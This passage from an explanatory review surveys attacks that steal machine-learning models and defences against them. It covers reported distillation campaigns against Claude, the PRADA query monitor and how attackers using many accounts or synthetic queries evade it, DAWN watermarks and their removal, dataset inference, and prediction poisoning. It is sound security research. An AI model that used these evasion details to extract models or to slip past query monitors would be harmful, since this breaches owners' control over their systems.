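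If Anthropic's account is right, the campaigns had aims similar to those of task-specific cloning but much larger budgets. In September it named specific abilities as targets, including coding, data analysis and the use of software tools. The campaigns used 16 million exchanges, which is 16,000 times the benchmark's usual budget. That averages about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts, so a limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have stopped the average account.

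Some of the alleged methods don't fit the idea of a query budget. ClawBeat lists buying other users' transcripts from resellers and secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude. A company that buys transcripts gets the target's answers without sending a query. Forwarding requests provides questions from real users, which may be better training data for the tasks those users care about than anything an attacker could invent.

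The accusers have commercial and political interests in the dispute. Semafor notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI. Allegations can't validate a threat without independent evidence, though Zhao and colleagues wrote in their June 2025 survey that "ongoing allegations" further validated this one. Even accurate counts of exchanges would show only how much material the rivals collected. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic's figures also don't measure how widespread the practice is in China. Measuring how much the rivals' models gained would require comparing them with versions trained without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies could easily make.

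## Defences and how they fare against each kind of attack

In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues divide defences into proactive ones, which make theft harder, and reactive ones, which detect an attack or help the owner prove one took place. Proactive defences usually make the model slightly worse for every customer. Reactive ones don't stop an attack by themselves, but the owner can respond to an alarm by blocking or misleading the suspicious customer without affecting the others. A defence doesn't have to be perfect, since a copy with low enough fidelity may be useless to the attacker.

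The paper counts in this table come from the survey's own classification, and one paper counts towards both monitors and differential privacy:

| Family | Papers | What the owner does | When it can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors (reactive) | 9 | Looks for suspicious patterns in queries | The attacker's queries differ from honest ones |
| Watermarks (reactive) | 4 | Plants secret behaviour that copies inherit | The owner can query the suspected copy |
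| Inherent identifiers (reactive) | 2 | Looks for a property that only the target and its copies share | The owner can query the suspected copy |
| Coarser outputs (proactive) | 2 | Returns labels instead of scores | The attacker needs the scores |
| Perturbation (proactive) | 12 | Alters the queries or the answers | The attacker relies on exact answers |
| Differential privacy (proactive) | 2 | Adds noise to answers near class boundaries | The attacker is trying to locate those boundaries |
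| Training from scratch (proactive) | 2 | Avoids public pre-trained weights | The attacker's substitute starts from such weights |
| Altered models (proactive) | 4 | Changes the architecture or parameters but keeps the function | The attacker wants the architecture or parameters |

The attacker's goal or method can rule out some of these defences. Someone who steals a penalty strength gets only a number, so the owner has no copied model to test for a watermark. Someone who wants to make adversarial examples has no reason to publish the copy, so the owner may never get to test it. An attacker who records a chip's power use may send no queries, so the owner needs hardware countermeasures instead of a query monitor.

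### Detecting an attack from its queries

The monitor in *PRADA*, by Juuti and colleagues, compares each customer's queries with one another. For every new image, it measures the distance to the nearest of that customer's stored images that the target model put in the same class. Honest customers' distances should roughly follow a normal distribution. An attacker who creates queries by altering earlier images in fixed steps instead produces many nearly identical distances.

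Once it has more than 100 distances, the monitor removes extreme values and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, a standard test of normality:

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

Here $d_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance, $\bar d$ is the average distance and the $a_i$ are constants derived from the normal distribution. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed and lower otherwise. The owner gets an alarm if $W$ falls below a chosen threshold, such as 0.95.

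Juuti and colleagues tested the monitor on classifiers of digits and traffic signs. To estimate how good the copy was when the monitor raised the alarm, they trained it only on the attacker's starting images. The last column gives the copy's fidelity after about 100,000 queries without a monitor.

| Target | Attack | Queries before the alarm | Fidelity at the alarm | Fidelity without a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
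| Digits | Papernot and colleagues | 120 | 40.0% | 95.1% |
| Digits | Juuti and colleagues | 130–140 | 82.9% | 97.9% |
| Traffic signs | Papernot and colleagues | 430 | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| Traffic signs | Juuti and colleagues | 440, or no alarm | 32.0% | 47.6% |
| Traffic signs | Juuti and colleagues, with colour changes | 440–550 | 32.0% | 62.5% |

The alarm came early enough to prevent most of the damage from the first attack in the table. It came late for the second, when the copy already agreed with the target on 82.9% of digits. An attack on a simple model could finish before the alarm, since Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 41 queries to calculate the parameters of a logistic regression, far fewer than the monitor needs for its first test.

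Honest customers can trigger false alarms. Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 customers who sent 6,000 images each, and counted how many blocks of 50 queries contained an alarm. The rate was zero for digits and at most 0.6% for traffic signs. A rate of 0.6% per block still means an average of about 0.7 alarms per customer.

With a threshold of 0.94, the monitor caught every attack on the traffic-sign classifier and had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. That rate excludes legitimate queries from a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Such queries caused many false alarms at the same threshold, and Juuti and colleagues concede that owners may not be able to rely on the monitor in every setting.

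They also estimated that, to avoid detection, an attacker who knew the test and its threshold would have to add at least three to ten times as many queries as the original attack used. Several simple attempts to avoid detection failed. Since the monitor examines each customer separately, an attacker with enough accounts could also escape it. Anthropic's allegation that rivals used about 24,000 accounts suggests that this is a practical problem.

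Other attacks escaped detection without being designed to. *ES Attack* reports that the monitor flagged none of the 300,000 synthetic images its attack first sent to a digit classifier, and that the monitor is too slow for a commercial service. *D-ADD* (2025) attributes the problem to the assumption that malicious queries come from clearly different distributions. That assumption fits attackers who mix real images with altered ones, but presumably not those who send only ordinary photographs, as in Knockoff Nets.

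### Marking the copy with wrong answers

Early watermarks trained the target to give secret wrong answers to certain inputs. They help against someone who takes the model file, but an attacker who trains a substitute on queries may never see those answers. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, put the watermark in the answers to the attacker's own queries:

1. For each input $x$, the service uses a secret key $K$ to calculate a number $h(K, x)$ between 0 and 1. The number looks random but is always the same for the same input.
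2. If $h(K, x)$ is below a small rate $r$, the service shuffles the highest probabilities and returns a wrong answer.
3. The service records which of each customer's inputs got a wrong answer.
4. If the owner later suspects that a published model is a copy, a judge sends it the recorded inputs. If it repeats more than half of the wrong answers, the judge concludes that it was trained on that customer's queries.

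An independent model is very unlikely to repeat many of the marked wrong answers. On a service with a million customers, 109 marked answers are enough to bring the chance of a false match below 1 in $2^{64}$ for a classifier with ten classes. A classifier with 256 classes needs only 27, because two models are less likely to agree by chance when there are more classes.

Szyller and colleagues made copies of six classifiers, three with the attack from *PRADA* and three with Knockoff Nets. The copies repeated between 71.17% and 100% of the wrong answers, so the test identified all six. Five were about as accurate as copies of unmarked targets, leaving the attacker with a usable model.

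Honest customers get wrong answers at the same rate as attackers, because the service can't tell them apart. The owner sets the rate from the number of queries that an attacker would need:

$$r = \frac{\text{number of marked answers needed}}{\text{number of queries an attacker needs}}$$

The paper prints this fraction upside down, but its results match the version given here. For a CIFAR-10 classifier and an attack with 100,000 queries, the rate is 0.109%, or about one wrong answer in 900. Across the six targets, it ranges from 0.027% to 0.426%.

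The service has to give a much larger share of wrong answers if the attacker needs fewer queries. To mark 109 answers, it would have to get 1.09% of them wrong over 10,000 queries, but 10.9% over 1,000. Later attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers produced fairly good copies with budgets this small. Against them, an owner would have to answer a much larger share of queries wrongly or accept weaker proof.

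Attackers who use multiple accounts also make watermarking harder for the owner. The copy still learns the whole watermark, because the same input gets the same answer whichever account sends it. But each account receives only part of the watermark, so the owner must mark more answers to identify them all. Szyller and colleagues calculate that the service could identify 35 cooperating accounts on the 256-class target while losing less than 1% in accuracy.

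The method is also no use against an attacker who keeps the copy private, a case that Szyller and colleagues exclude. They found that an attacker with unlimited real data could remove the watermark without losing accuracy, but one with limited data could not. They consider limited data the normal case and give medical images as an example. This assumption is less convincing for everyday photographs, since Atli, Szyller and colleagues describe the Knockoff Nets attacker as having an unlimited supply of them.

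### Recognising a copy by its training data

The defence in *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) involves no wrong answers. Training tends to move a model's class boundaries away from its training examples, so a model is usually a little more certain about those examples than about new ones. Maini and colleagues found that copies inherit some of this extra certainty.

They first analyse a simple linear classifier. Its inputs contain some useful features and $D$ features of pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the true class $y$ is 1 or −1, the margin $y f(x)$ measures how firmly the classifier gives the right answer. The average margin is larger on the training examples $S$ than on new examples from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

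$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[y f(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[y f(x)\big] = D\sigma^2$$

The difference arises because the classifier learns some of the noise in its training examples. This difference is too small to show whether any single example was in the training set. With 50,000 training examples and 900 noise features, a test on one example would be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Over the whole training set, however, the random variation averages out, and the chance of a wrong verdict falls to about $10^{-26}$.

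The owner measures how far training images and new images lie from the suspected copy's class boundaries. The owner can calculate these distances with white-box access, which a court might order, but with access only to the copy's labels has to estimate them by altering each image until its label changes. The owner then uses a statistical test to check whether the training images lie farther from the boundaries than the new images do, by more than chance would explain.

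On four image datasets, Maini and colleagues could identify stolen models with more than 99% confidence by revealing only 50 training images. Their method doesn't change the target model, so honest customers get the same predictions. But the owner has to reveal private examples, which could be a problem if they are medical records.

The method's main weakness is false accusations. Oliynyk and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues where the method wrongly identified an independent model as stolen because its training data came from the same distribution as the owner's. The linear analysis doesn't predict this because it treats the noise in one training set as unrelated to the noise in another, but separate sets of real photographs may have more in common. The method is also unsuitable for models trained on public data, because anyone may train on the same images.

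Ownership checks can also be abused by dishonest accusers. In the 2025 talk *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, Asokan describes work by Zhang and colleagues in which an accuser prepares false evidence of ownership against an independent model and still passes the official check. A judge could generate the evidence instead, but that would create a bottleneck. The judge could also check how the accuser produced it, but that takes a lot of resources. Most earlier research considered only suspects who try to hide a theft.

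### Giving less useful answers

The simplest proactive defence is to return less detail. Hiding the scores made it about 50 times as expensive for Tramèr and colleagues to copy a logistic regression exactly, but didn't prevent it. *ES Attack* tested two milder measures, rounding the scores and returning only the highest ones, against its own data-free attack:

| What the target classifies | Copy's accuracy, no defence | With rounded scores | With only the top scores |
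|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 93.19% | 92.58% | 88.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.79% | 80.31% | 69.64% |
| Digits | 92.03% | 96.69% | 95.43% |
| Japanese characters | 90.37% | 90.03% | 91.11% |

Rounding had almost no effect on three of the copies. Returning only the top scores lowered the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy by 11 points. The digit copy was more accurate with either defence, presumably because results vary between training runs.

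Juuti and colleagues found that hiding the scores barely changed fidelity but reduced the transferability of adversarial examples, so it protects better against an attacker who wants such examples than against one who wants a faithful copy. Their targets had at most 43 classes, however. Atli and colleagues found that hiding the scores made copies much less accurate on tasks with 200 or more classes.

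Orekondy and colleagues instead proposed returning misleading scores, a defence called prediction poisoning or maximising angular deviation (MAD). As *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes it, the service mixes the true answer with a poisoned one:

$$y' = (1 - \alpha)\, f(x) + \alpha\, \eta$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of poison and $\eta$ is a false set of probabilities. Let $g(y)$ be the gradient that a substitute would follow if it learned from the answer $y$. The service chooses $\eta$ to make the angle $\theta$ between the poisoned and true gradients as large as possible:

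$$\cos\theta = \frac{g(y') \cdot g(f(x))}{\lVert g(y') \rVert\, \lVert g(f(x)) \rVert}$$

Suppose the true scores for a photograph are 0.6 for finch, 0.3 for wren and 0.1 for everything else, and the poison puts all its probability on wren. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the customer sees 0.54 for finch and 0.37 for wren, so the label is still right. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the scores become 0.42 and 0.51, and the label is wrong.

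A defence that leaves the top label unchanged does not hinder an attacker who uses only labels, and *D-ADD* concludes that such defences offer "almost no protection" against label-only attacks. Changing the label, however, gives honest customers wrong answers too. *Isolation and Induction* likewise describes MAD as protecting the model at the expense of accuracy for honest users.

*Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reports that one setting of prediction poisoning lowered the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.56% to 89.45%. The paper also tested adaptive misinformation, which gives wrong answers mainly to inputs unlike the target's training data. This should leave most honest customers unaffected, but accuracy still fell to 85.14% at one setting. According to the 2023 survey, the paper's label-only attack broke both defences.

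Later work made poisoning more efficient. *How to Steer Your Adversary* replaces MAD's approximate search with an algorithm that provably finds the best alteration for its objective. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, this defence keeps the total change to the scores below a set limit. That should reduce the harm to honest customers, but it doesn't remove the dilemma over labels.

Differential privacy has a similar weakness. Zheng and colleagues added noise to answers near class boundaries, so that an attacker couldn't tell exactly where a boundary lay. Haonan Yan and colleagues broke this defence and proposed a replacement that also monitors queries and adjusts the noise when it detects a likely attack.

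### Changing the model itself

An owner can also make the target harder to copy by training it from scratch. Atli and colleagues found that Knockoff Nets was much less effective against such targets. But their from-scratch classifiers were less accurate than the pre-trained ones, by 6.6 points on traffic signs and 10.1 on CIFAR-10, perhaps partly because they were smaller. The protection may also work only if the attacker has to use unrelated photographs. In the March 2025 experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, an attacker with images from the target's problem domain copied a from-scratch target almost as well as a pre-trained one.

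Other defences protect the architecture or the weights. Xu and colleagues trained a simpler network to imitate part of the original and released that instead, which hides the original architecture. Chabanne and colleagues added redundant layers that leave the network's function almost unchanged but make its weights harder for an attacker to calculate. The 2023 survey's guideline recommends that owners who want to protect a novel architecture alter the model. Altering it wouldn't stop an attacker who only wants a substitute that behaves similarly.

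### The line-up of attacks and defences

Oliynyk and colleagues compiled two tables of published attacks and defences, one setting 14 attacks against 12 reactive defences and the other setting 19 attacks against 15 proactive ones. They count a defence as broken if it failed on at least one dataset. They count its effect as limited if the attack's performance fell by less than 5% or a monitor raised the alarm too late.

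Fewer than one in five of the 453 pairings have any entry. The following counts include results that researchers claimed or expected without running an experiment:

| Defence | Stopped the attack | Limited or disputed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning labels only | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| The monitor from *PRADA* | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Prediction poisoning (MAD) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| DAWN | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dataset inference | 0 | 1 | 0 |
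| Six later monitors together | 22 | 1 | 0 |

Studies disagree on how well returning only labels, without scores, defends against Knockoff Nets. Orekondy and colleagues, who invented the attack, found that the defence had a limited effect, while Atli and colleagues reported that it worked. Both could be right, since hiding the scores made Atli and colleagues' copied models much worse on some tasks but barely affected them on others.

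Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that results depend on who runs the test, because researchers know their own method best and put more effort into it. Their tables support this. All 21 entries marked as broken cite a paper that introduced the attack, and about six in seven of the entries for successful defences cite the paper that introduced the defence. Publication habits probably contribute, since few researchers would publish a failed attack or defence.

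The record of the six later monitors is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Of its 23 entries, 22 are successes reported in the papers that introduced the monitors. The other comes from Dziedzic and colleagues, who claimed, without an experiment, that a monitor they had proposed earlier would have only a limited effect on their new attack. Dataset inference is unbroken in the line-up, but its only entry there also rests on a claim with no experiment behind it.

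The survey suggests that owners combine several defences. This could cover more kinds of attack, but the defences may interfere with one another. Asokan describes experiments in which he and Szyller paired watermarks and dataset inference with differential privacy and with training against adversarial examples. They report conflicts, which they define as combinations that make the model much less accurate or either protection much less effective.

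### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows which defence the owner uses and adjusts the attack to it. Oliynyk and colleagues wrote in 2023 that few researchers on model stealing had considered such attackers, although they were common in research on adversarial examples. The exceptions include three groups that designed attacks on their own defences. Juuti and colleagues estimated what it would take to avoid their monitor, Szyller and colleagues tried several ways of removing their watermark, and Maini and colleagues report that their method, dataset inference, works against adaptive attackers.

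Recent assessments of these defences are pessimistic. *D-ADD* calls effective and easily deployed protection against the latest behaviour-stealing attacks an unsolved problem, though it also proposes its own defence, which is a motive for finding fault with earlier ones. Asokan has less reason to be harsh, since he helped design both DAWN and the monitor from *PRADA*, but in his 2025 talk he judged that current methods of preventing or detecting model stealing are not effective and that watermarks tend not to be robust. He considers inherent identifiers a promising deterrent if researchers can prevent false accusations.

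Work from 2026 gives two examples of attackers adapting to a defence. *Breaking TraintoDefend* presents an attack on a specific defence against weight recovery. In the other example, providers had restricted users' control over logits after an earlier attack, and Ellis and colleagues estimated the width of language models without that control. Their method needed far more tokens, so the restriction made the attack much more expensive but did not prevent it.

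### Defences for language models

In their June 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues sort defences for language models by what they protect: the model, its training data or its prompts. Many were already known from work on image classifiers, including watermarks, limits on access, filtered outputs and query monitoring. They warn that, as attacks come to need fewer queries, an attacker may finish before the defence takes effect.

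In their general survey of August 2025, Zhao and colleagues call the range of defences fragmented and say that practitioners struggle to choose between them. The October 2026 benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* should make the choice easier, because it compares defences under matched conditions. In 2023, Oliynyk and colleagues had called for a large, independent comparison of this kind.

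The owner of a language model faces a version of the dilemma over labels. The owner can't put errors in the text without harming honest customers, who read the same text that an attacker trains on. If the owner changes only the wording, an attacker can still learn the task, since rewording marked answers barely changed a copy's accuracy in the benchmark.
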